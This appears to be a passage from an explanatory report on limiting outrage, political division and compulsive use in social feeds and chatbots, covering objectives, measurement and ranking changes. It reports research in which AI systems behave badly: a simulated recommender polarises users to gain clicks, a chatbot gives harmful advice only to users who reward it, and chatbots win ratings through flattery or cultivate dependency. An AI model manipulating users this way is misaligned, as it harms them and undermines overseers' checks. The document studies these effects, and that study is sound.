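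Under the general theorem, fully optimising an incomplete objective pushes true value below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, for any chosen level of value, the achievable states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute are enough to meet this requirement, under some further technical conditions.

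The reply-maximising feed's objective leaves out the user's calm. The ranker will therefore replace a post with an angry one that draws even slightly more replies, however much the angry post upsets the user.

The theorem's assumptions can fail, so it doesn't prove that every such feed leads to fury. Calm and replies may not compete, as on a bread recipe forum where the friendliest posts draw the most replies. The harm is also limited, because a person can be angry on at most 31 days a month. A real ranker has a finite supply of posts and makes imperfect predictions, so it falls well short of full optimisation.

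Which proxies are "unhackable", meaning that a gain in the proxy never comes with a loss in the true objective, also depends on the range of behaviour available to the system. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems on this by Skalse and colleagues. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and those equivalent to the true objective. If it chooses from a finite list of behaviours, other unhackable proxies exist under mild conditions, though an AI tool's replies may not form such a list. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't show whether the behaviour a system ends up with is harmful.

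Companies also revise their objectives, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each round of revision makes people better off if designers keep updating the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. But designers can make these updates only if they can see what the last round made worse, so somebody has to measure the anger that the formula omits.

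Taken literally, the omission test would also reject a sensible remedy, a ranker that subtracts points for outrage, because outrage is part of its objective. The test would still accept the reply-maximising feed.

### Not using outrage as a means

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, helps to separate provoking anger for gain from causing it by accident. In the reply-maximising feed, one path runs from the choice of post through the user's anger to a reply, and so to the objective. Another runs through the user's interest in the subject instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its objective. Such a path is not sufficient, because anger might lie on it and still reduce replies.

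Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train a system without rewarding it for results it gets by making people angry. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and anger could be another. A path-specific objective gives the system credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

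For the feed, the designers would first choose a default action, such as showing a random post. They would then predict how likely the user would be to reply to each candidate post if the user's anger stayed at its level under that default. Suppose a post accusing the council of corruption has a 4% chance of a reply and a post about a garden has a 1% chance. With anger held at its default level, the council post's chance might fall to 0.8%, so the garden post would rank first. But if residents had evidence to add and would reply calmly, the council post might still have a 2% chance and rank first. It could then anger many readers as a side effect.

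A system trained this way may also exploit anger that it did not cause. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 points for reaching it by a short path that a person is blocking. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, a feed trained this way would have no incentive to make a calm user angry, but it could show angry posts to a user who was already angry.

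The method depends on strong assumptions. Designers need the right causal diagram, some way to observe the user's state and a suitable default. Experiments cannot identify the required effects over more than one step, so designers must calculate them in a simulation or make further assumptions. The delicate part must also be "stable", meaning a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident.

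Farquhar and colleagues simulated a case where stability fails, in which users of a recommender became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed what users liked.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses similar diagrams to look for systems that change users to make them more profitable. Such tampering is "learnable" if changing a user's hidden opinions could raise the system's long-term reward. A system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change opinions.

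They demonstrated this with a simulated recommender that chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. It was rewarded for clicks and recorded only what it had shown and what the user had clicked, so neither its objective nor its data included political opinion. With left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. Training repeatedly led to this tampering, even though a crude alternative with no polarising strategy earned similar rewards.

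The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more attached to their own side when shown articles from the other. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can discover such an effect, not that real users respond this way. Their diagram requires only the assumption that recommendations affect opinions and that opinions affect clicks. Their test for exploitation requires more, because it compares the system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions, and designers can build such a world only in simulation.

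Designers might try to prevent such plans by making the system optimise only for the next click. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist produces a net gain from the third step. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might still show him clickbait, which earns points immediately and reduces his trust later. Likewise, a feed that maximises only the next reply can still provoke a user now, even though it can't plan to make them angrier next month.

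Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences instead of removing the reward it gets from changing them. Their system predicts how a user's preferences would develop under a new recommender. It then scores the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by those the user started with, and by those the user would have developed with random recommendations. The sum of the three scores discourages the system from choosing items that please users only because it has changed their preferences.

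In simulation, the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%. The value of what users chose, judged by their initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the trade-off may differ in size on real feeds. The method can learn from past data how preferences change, but it assumes that designers already know how preferences lead to choices. It also penalises a shift in preferences whether or not the system gains from it, so it covers side effects that a path-specific objective would allow. It is a form of baseline test, because it needs something to measure the shift against.

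### Setting a fixed limit

A fixed limit applies whatever caused the anger. If the limit is 10 angry days, the reply-maximising feed fails at 12, whether its ranker provoked the user or passed on bad news. A limit is therefore easier to test than a claim about means, because the test requires a measurement but no causal diagram. But a limit is also blunt, since even a chronological feed might exceed 10 days in the month of a massacre or a disputed election, and most people would not want the feed to hide that news.

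If anger brings replies, the ranker will tend to show about as much of it as the limit allows, because the permitted ordering with the most replies will often be close to that limit. Designers should therefore set the limit at a level they would accept as the normal result.

They must also decide whether the limit applies to each user or to the average. If 5% of users are angry on 28 days a month and the other 95% on 9 days, the average is 9.95 days and the feed passes. This matters for chatbots too. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to give harmful advice only to the 2% who would reward it, so its average behaviour looked good.

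### Compared with what?

A baseline is an alternative that could have happened, used in place of the fixed number. The table compares the reply-maximising feed with three alternatives for the same user. It also includes a milder version of the feed, which leaves the user angry on 8 days a month.

| Baseline | Angry days under the baseline | Reply-maximising feed (12) | Milder version (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
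| Chronological feed | 9 | Fails | Passes |
| No use of the app | 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Feed based on what the user says they want | 14 | Passes | Passes |

A chronological feed is the easiest of these baselines to test, because a company can give it to a random group of users and isolate what the ranking adds. But past ranking can still affect what appears in a chronological feed, because it can change whom people follow, as it did on X. If ranking has already led people to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds will also contain more angry posts, and the ranker will look better than it should.

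Comparing a platform with not using it also captures harm that both kinds of feed share. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarised and raised their reported well-being, though they also followed the news less. The experiment that gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020 found no detectable effect on affective polarisation. The studies differed in their timing and measures, but they show how a platform that seems harmless when compared with a chronological feed could still prove harmful when compared with not using it.

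The no-use baseline can be too strict. A news app that reports a real scandal will make some people angrier than if they had never opened it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that people's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, only a system that does nothing satisfies the rule. The baseline can also be too lenient. Kanwal and Tran point out that leaving someone's existing path undisturbed doesn't help if that path already includes addiction.

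They suggest capping influence instead of banning it. At each moment, designers would estimate how far the user's expected preferences with the system are from those with the baseline, and would limit both that distance at any moment and its total over time. The baseline can vary with the product, so designers might compare a tutoring system with a human tutor. This suits chatbots, which have no chronological version. Designers could compare a companion app with no use, an ordinary assistant or conversation between friends, and an evening with the app might look better than an evening alone but worse than one with friends.

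Basing the comparison on what users say they want respects differences between people, but it can permit a lot of outrage. The user in the table enjoys attacks on the other party and asks for more of them. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted real tweets by stated preference, attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

The system can also change what people want. Bob would not ask for conspiracy theories until he had seen some, and then he would ask for more. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. If Bob's later wishes count, the system has an incentive to change them. If only the earliest wishes count, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy ideas that its user would otherwise have come to question. The system could instead be required to leave every version of Bob at least as well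 off as he would be without it. This avoids both problems, but often leaves doing nothing as the only option.

Standard chatbot training tends to favour what people want after reading an answer over what they wanted before, because raters judge the answer only then. A model can therefore earn higher ratings by winning raters over with flattery or a show of authority.

### Do such limits override people's choices?

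One objection to any of these limits is that it is paternalistic. Adults choose which apps to open and which posts to answer. Some enjoy political arguments, and some anger is justified, such as anger at a corrupt council. On this view, a designer who reduces outrage in a feed puts their own taste above its users' taste.

Users choose from a selection that the ranker has already made, so a ranker with no limits still influences their choices. Some limits interfere less than others. Farquhar and colleagues do not want designers to decide which preferences users ought to have. Their method only removes the system's incentive to manipulate those preferences, so a user who seeks out an angry debate can still have one.

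A more direct reply is that what people click on can differ from what they want on reflection. Where they differ, as they did for political tweets in the Twitter audit, a limit could bring the feed closer to users' own wishes. This reply works only if someone asks users what they want and accepts the answer. A designer who assumes that no thoughtful person could want an angry post is still being paternalistic.

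Considered wishes can also conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to help her buy fast food. Obeying the later order respects her present choice but defeats the purpose of the earlier one. Kanwal and Tran would judge the outcome by whether the person endorses it at the end of a chosen period. Because the system might have changed the person's preferences to get that endorsement, they also limit how far it may shift those preferences during the period. Designers must still choose the period and the limit, so the method makes their value judgements explicit but does not remove them.

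The reply that appeals to users' considered preferences is strongest for compulsive use, which by definition continues against the user's considered wishes or despite harming them. It is weaker for outrage and division, because some people want attacks on their opponents even after thinking it over. Limiting what those people see needs a different justification, such as preventing harm to the targets of their anger or to political life. Such a limit is not paternalistic, because it protects other people, but whoever imposes it has to show that the harm to others is real.

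## How can outrage, division and addiction be measured?

A limit of ten angry days a month is useful only if someone can count angry days. No company can question every user every day, so designers rely on software that labels text, surveys of a sample of users, and records of behaviour. Each method has its own errors, which carry over to any guardrail that depends on it.

### Counting outrage in text

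Moral outrage is narrower than anger. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, counts a tweet as outrage if its author is reacting to a perceived breach of their own morals, feels something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone or wants them punished. For example, a passenger who wants an airline's managers prosecuted for dragging a man off a plane is outraged, while one who complains that a delay ruined the day is only angry.

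To find outrage in millions of tweets, the researchers trained a text classifier, a program that learns how to sort texts from examples that people have labelled. They used 26,000 tweets about five American controversies. Groups of five liberals and five conservatives labelled the first 16,000, and experts labelled the rest. The classifier agreed with the labels 75% of the time. About 44% of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that marked every tweet as free of outrage would have agreed 56% of the time.

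The classifier's F1 score was 0.71. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really contain outrage, with recall, the share of outraged tweets that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. A recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would produce roughly these results. Suppose a company used such a classifier on a feed where 10% of posts contain outrage:

share flagged = (0.7 × 10%) + (0.2 × 90%) = 25%

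If the company then halved the true share of outraged posts, the flagged share would fall by only a tenth, to 22.5%, because most of the flagged posts were false alarms. A threshold on the flagged share therefore means little until someone has estimated the classifier's error rates on the feed in question. Brady and colleagues advise researchers to validate the classifier again before applying it to new material, since it was trained on political arguments on Twitter.

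### The Perspective API

Many researchers have measured toxicity instead of outrage because a free tool made that easy. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered the Perspective API, an online service that scores short texts from 0 to 1. The main attribute it scores is toxicity, which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language as attributes.

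Perspective can also score constructive qualities. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes six of these "bridging attributes": affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story and reasoning. For example, a comment scores for curiosity if it asks a follow-up question to understand someone better.

Perspective API still works for existing users, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it stopped taking new requests after February 2026 and will shut down on 31 December, with no help for users moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can examine the tool after it closes.

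Toxicity is a poor proxy for outrage. Measuring it would count swearing at a referee, which is not necessarily a moral complaint, and could miss outrage in a polite demand to jail a minister. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility. They also question Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments drive people away, because in one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

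The scores are easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled them to a collection of texts, half of which were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 7 to 3. In a feed where only 5% of posts are toxic, the same score would imply a chance of about 11%, because the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a comment is 70% toxic, or that 70% of readers would object to it.

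Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the texts were identical. A company using Perspective for a guardrail metric could have reported the same fall without changing its feed.

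Replacements don't yet solve these problems. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that anyone can download and keep at a fixed version, checked against human labels. Researchers need such models in practice. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a lecture on a joint effort to test less harmful feed rankings, Budak (2026) discusses the project's reliance on toxicity scores and the difficulty of constructing outcomes to measure.

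### Language models as raters

A general language model can rate posts using a written definition, without thousands of labelled examples. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions of eight attitudes that threaten democracy, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. The model rated each post from 1 to 3 on each attitude, and the researchers added up the ratings.

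On 200 test posts, GPT-4's total scores agreed well with those of human annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.78. Alpha was 0.81 for hostility to the other party but −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices. For support for undemocratic candidates, GPT-4 gave the same rating as the annotators on 97.5% of posts, yet alpha was only 0.32. Alpha can be low despite such close agreement when an attitude is so rare that almost every post gets the lowest rating, so raw accuracy is a misleading guide to rare harms.

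The wording of the instructions may partly explain the failure on undemocratic practices. GPT-4 was told to give a post a 2 if it had name-calling or exaggeration but no support for such practices, and a 3 if it had name-calling, exaggeration and support for such practices. A calm post in favour of closing polling stations in the other party's areas doesn't fit the description for a 1, a 2 or a 3.

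Rating errors can also change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates that researchers who use leading models to label text have about a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong statistical conclusion. The risk was 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for ideology and framing with some models. Missed effects were more common than false ones, so a guardrail that uses such ratings may be more likely to miss a real rise in outrage than to flag a false one.

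Human labels are not a perfect standard. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert reviewed posts in which language models had found much more moral content than human annotators had, and sided with the models in most cases. People can also overestimate outrage. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In three studies, these guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. Readers' guesses about happiness showed no such bias.

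Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data, but reproduced the results after correcting it. Readers' overperception of outrage matters if a company wants to know how angry its users are when they post. A classifier trained on readers' judgements will tend to overstate that anger, even if it fairly accurately measures the outrage readers perceive.

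The direct way to find out what a post makes its readers feel is to ask them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) placed short surveys between the posts in people's X feeds, where users could rate how angry they felt at that moment on a slider from 0 to 100. The experiment changed these answers but not the emotions people reported in a survey after it ended, so a company that asked only once a month might miss the effect. However, frequent questions annoy people, and those who keep answering may differ from those who don't.

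Asking users how they feel is even more important for chatbots. A reply such as "You're right, your sister has never respected you" could make the user furious with the sister, but a classifier that scores only the reply could pass it because it contains no swearing or insult to the user. A better test would ask users how angry they are before and after a conversation, then compare the change with the change for another version of the chatbot.

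### When the anger is justified

In April 2017, a video showed a passenger being injured as he was forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines flight. One tweet in the outrage classifier's data expressed disgust at the airline and called its conduct unacceptable. The classifier correctly flagged the tweet as outrage. But many people would say the disgust was justified, and a limit that ranked such tweets lower would have made criticism of United less visible.

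The most serious objection to limiting outrage is that a limit covering all outrage alike harms people with little power more than others, and protects whoever they are angry with. Powerful people and companies can use money, lawyers and official contacts to get their way, but people without those advantages often depend on public anger to draw attention to a wrong.

Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) provides the philosophical basis for this objection, though it is about politics in general, not feeds. Anger is apt, or fitting, only if the angry person knows of a genuine moral violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Whether anger is apt does not depend on whether it does any good.

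Critics since the Stoics have argued that anger makes things worse for the people who feel it. At the Cambridge Union in 1965, the conservative editor William F. Buckley accepted much of what James Baldwin said about the treatment of Black Americans, but warned that their anger would meet with white violence. Srinivasan compares this kind of advice to that of an unfaithful lover who says, "Don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more." Even if the prediction is true, it doesn't answer the complaint. Srinivasan argues that having to choose between fitting anger and their own interests is a further injustice to victims, which she calls "affective injustice".

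One reply is that limiting what a ranker promotes doesn't silence people, because angry users can still post and their followers can still see the posts in a chronological feed. This answers the charge of censorship but doesn't fully meet the objection. Someone with a video of police brutality may have only forty followers, so other people would depend on recommendations to find it.

Unlimited outrage is also unlikely to help the powerless. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that men gain more status from anger than women do, and that anger moves white Americans to political action more than it does Black Americans. Powerful people can also direct outrage at minorities. A feed that promotes whatever angers people most is therefore not a neutral alternative to one that limits outrage.

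Designers could target only threats, dehumanising language and attacks on whole groups, and leave other moral criticism alone. Srinivasan argues that critics of anger can't escape the problem by saying they object only to anger's stereotypical expressions. But a ranker can work only with expressions of anger, and a threat against an official's children is wrong even if the grievance behind it is just.

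Software could not simply exempt apt anger, because it can't determine from a post's text whether the accusation is true. Another controversy in the classifier's data began with a viral video in which students from Covington, a Catholic school in Kentucky, appeared to harass a Native American man. Later footage suggested a more complicated encounter, and several news outlets retracted stories. Srinivasan considers anger based on a reasonable mistake excusable but not apt, and no classifier could have distinguished such anger from apt anger on the first day.

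The known errors of toxicity classifiers strengthen the objection. Perspective rated harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Hartmann and colleagues also cite findings that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, treats replies to hate speech as hateful, and misses hate speech that contains no obviously hateful words. A ranker that penalised posts for high toxicity scores could therefore demote replies to abuse and fail to demote abuse that is politely worded.

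The objection therefore defeats any plan to eliminate outrage, and any penalty whose error rates nobody has checked across dialects and groups. It has less force against a limit on how much extra outrage the ranking adds, especially if users don't want the extra posts.

### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists distinguish between two kinds of division. Issue polarization is the distance between people's policy views. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. Two neighbours who disagree about immigration and vote for different parties can still like each other, in which case they are divided only in the first sense.

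Division is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Jia and colleagues told participants that ratings above 50 meant they felt favourable and warm towards the group, ratings below 50 meant they did not, and 50 meant they felt neither warm nor cold. If a Democrat gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25, the gap is 55 degrees.

The gap can shrink just because someone likes their own party less. If that person's rating of Democrats falls to 70, the gap narrows to 45, even though they like Republicans no better. Jia and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the rating of the other party, but that measure misses growing devotion to one's own side.

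A single rating is also noisy, because people use the scale differently and some may picture a party's politicians while others picture its voters. In the study by Jia and colleagues, ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 22 degrees. By a standard statistical rule, an experiment with that much variation would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-degree difference. Researchers need fewer people if they survey the same people before and after the experiment, because much of the noise comes from lasting differences between people.

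Piccardi and colleagues equate a two-degree change with about three years of rising hostility in the United States. A company that dismissed a change that small as noise could miss a real effect across millions of users.

Social-distance questions are about relationships instead of degrees of warmth. For example, a researcher may ask how comfortable someone would be with a supporter of the other party as a neighbour, a close friend or a son-in-law. The answers are easier to interpret than degrees, but people are still predicting how they would feel. Someone who says they would hate to have a Republican in the family may get on well with a Republican son-in-law.

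Surveys are too slow to guide a ranker post by post, so designers also measure the content that might cause division. Piccardi and colleagues had a language model check political posts for the same eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues used, and counted a post as divisive if it expressed at least four. Before the experiment changed anything, 10.6% of the posts participants viewed met that standard. This number can be updated every minute, but it measures only exposure, so a company still needs the feeling thermometer survey to find out whether exposure changes how people feel.

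A feed that makes people warmer towards their opponents but leaves their policy disagreements unchanged is a hard case. It meets the goal of a guardrail on affective polarization. People have real conflicts over taxes or abortion, and a company that tried to make their opinions converge would be steering politics. But greater warmth doesn't guarantee respect for democratic rules. When Jia and colleagues tested feeds that reduced dislike of the other party, participants' support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings or rejecting election results, did not fall.

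A ranking algorithm can also change people's opinions on current issues without detectably changing affective polarization, as X's did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Neither measure can therefore replace the other. A designer who cares about democratic norms as well as hostility has to measure both, and must judge separately whether a shift in opinion comes from informing people or manipulating them.

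### Heavy use and compulsive use

Heavy use isn't always compulsive. A translator may spend six hours a day with a chatbot because the job requires it, while someone else may spend 40 minutes a night with a companion app after promising each evening to go to bed instead. Only the second person shows a sign of compulsive use. Official language often fails to separate heavy use from compulsive use. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still lacks a precise definition and that a European Parliament resolution uses the phrase "excessive or compulsive use".

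Psychologists often describe behavioural addiction with six components, a model associated with Mark Griffiths:

| Component | Possible sign in a chatbot user |
|---|---|
| Salience | Thinks about the chatbot constantly |
| Mood modification | Uses it to escape bad feelings |
| Tolerance | Needs longer sessions for the same effect |
| Withdrawal | Feels anxious or upset without it |
| Conflict | Neglects work, studies or relationships |
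| Relapse | Deletes the app, then installs it again |

Researchers at the University of British Columbia used six such components to analyse 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers found three main patterns: role-play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some people could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one reported chest pain when not chatting.

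The researchers also identified features that may make quitting harder. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and when people tried to delete their Character.ai accounts, they were shown a message about the love and memories they would lose. Loneliness also contributed. For people with emotional attachments to chatbots, building relationships offline helped most.

Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. The Reddit study shows that some people experience their chatbot use as addictive and say it disrupts their lives. It can't show how common this is, because its posts came from people already worried about addiction. The posts also can't establish whether the chatbot caused a person's distress or the distress led them to the chatbot.

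A harder case is a housebound widower who talks to a companion app for three hours every evening and calls it the best part of the day. He thinks about it often and uses it to feel better, so he shows salience and mood modification, but a keen gardener could show both too. Without withdrawal, conflict or relapse, there is little reason to call his use compulsive. If he had stopped answering his daughter's calls, there would be more reason for concern, even if he didn't mind, because the app might be replacing something that does him more good.

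### What people's own limits reveal

Economists look for compulsive use by offering people a way to limit their own future screen time. A person with perfect self-control gains nothing from such a limit, since they could stop without it. Someone who accepts the limit, and uses their phone less as a result, shows that they expected to use it more than they wanted to.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They based the estimate on an economic model and a randomised experiment, in which they offered some people a tool for limiting their future screen time and paid others to cut their social media use for a while. The limits reduced use substantially, and the effect of the payments continued after the money stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

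The 31% figure is a share of use, not the share of users who are addicted, and it depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment suggested that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they may set their limits too loosely. A platform could adapt the method by asking users how long they want to spend and recording the minutes beyond that. The default would then matter a great deal, because many people never change it.

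Behavioural records cost even less to collect because they don't require a survey. A company can log use between midnight and five in the morning, return visits within a minute of closing the app, dismissed time reminders, and repeated deletion and reinstallation. Late-night use can't establish compulsion by itself, because night nurses, new parents and people in other time zones also use apps during those hours, but it is a reason to ask someone about control and sleep. A rise in late-night use in an A/B test is more informative, because both groups should include similar numbers of these users.

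### Wanting a chatbot and liking it

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want an experience more while enjoying it less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could produce such a separation. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list that corresponds to a trait, and adding or subtracting it while the model runs strengthens or weakens that trait. The researchers made one for relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures. They applied it to the open model Llama-3.1-70B at five doses, from −1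 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly).

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned conversation topics, so some people discussed personal matters and others policy. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later.

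In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, the researchers asked users how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster over the month. Users of these versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. However, their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined.

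Attachment and appeal peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and very intense friendliness put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. Random variation alone would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. Relationship-seeking produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and about one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

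A month with the relationship-seeking chatbot made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations) emotional health than those who discussed policy. The friendlier versions improved mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can cause liking and wanting to diverge in ordinary users, but not that the chatbot made anyone addicted. Participants used the chatbot on a set schedule, so the trial could not measure whether they would use it more than they wished. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also not a loss of control, and the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

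Even so, the result shows a weakness in common tests. Raters who compare two answers, or users in a week-long A/B test, judge a friendly chatbot while its appeal is near its highest. To detect dependency, a company would have to follow the same people for at least several weeks and track liking, wanting and control separately.

### Choosing a metric

The most practical metrics for outrage, division and addiction have different units, so a designer can't add them into a single harm score without deciding how to weight them, for example how many degrees of dislike should count the same as an hour of lost sleep.

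| Harm | Metric | Unit | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage in content | Posts flagged by a classifier or language model | Share of posts viewed | False alarms swamp real changes, and justified anger counts too |
| Outrage in users | Surveys within a feed, or before and after a chat | Points from 0 to 100 | Anger fades quickly, and many users don't answer |
| Division | Feeling thermometer for the other side | Degrees from 0 to 100 | Warmth can rise without more respect for democratic rules |
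| Division | Social-distance questions | Level of comfort | Answers may not predict behaviour |
| Compulsive use of feeds | Use beyond the user's own limit | Minutes per day | People set loose limits or keep the default |
| Compulsive use of chatbots | Change in wanting compared with liking, plus questions about control | Points per week | Attachment can look like addiction |

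## How can a limit be built into a feed's ranking?

A designer who has a metric for outrage, division or compulsive use still has to make the ranker respond to it. The easiest change is to stop rewarding one signal that attracts harmful posts. A designer can also remove posts, subtract points for harm, cap the average amount of harm, or replace engagement with a different objective. To limit harm that builds up over weeks, the ranker has to account for longer-term effects.

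### Dropping a signal

The best-known case is Facebook's reduction of the weight its ranking gave to the angry-face reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the changes using internal documents. Facebook set the weight at five likes in 2017, when it wanted to reverse a decline in posting and took an emoji reaction as a sign of stronger feeling than a like. It cut the weight to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it cut the weight to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each.

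After the weight reached zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

The change may have had so little downside because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even if each angry reaction counted as five likes, they would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement.

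Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the article focused on anger when Facebook had given all the new reactions the same extra weight. This correction makes the case more useful to designers because it shows that a weight can promote anger even if nobody singled it out.

Facebook could have gone further and given the angry reaction a negative weight, but an angry face can mean either that the user dislikes the post or that they share its author's anger at something else. One employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. With a weight of zero, angry reactions neither raise nor lower such posts in the ranking.

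Anger can still raise a post's score after one signal is dropped from the ranking. If clicks on the angry face no longer count, angry users can still raise the score by commenting, and Facebook had counted some comments as up to 30 likes.

### Filtering posts

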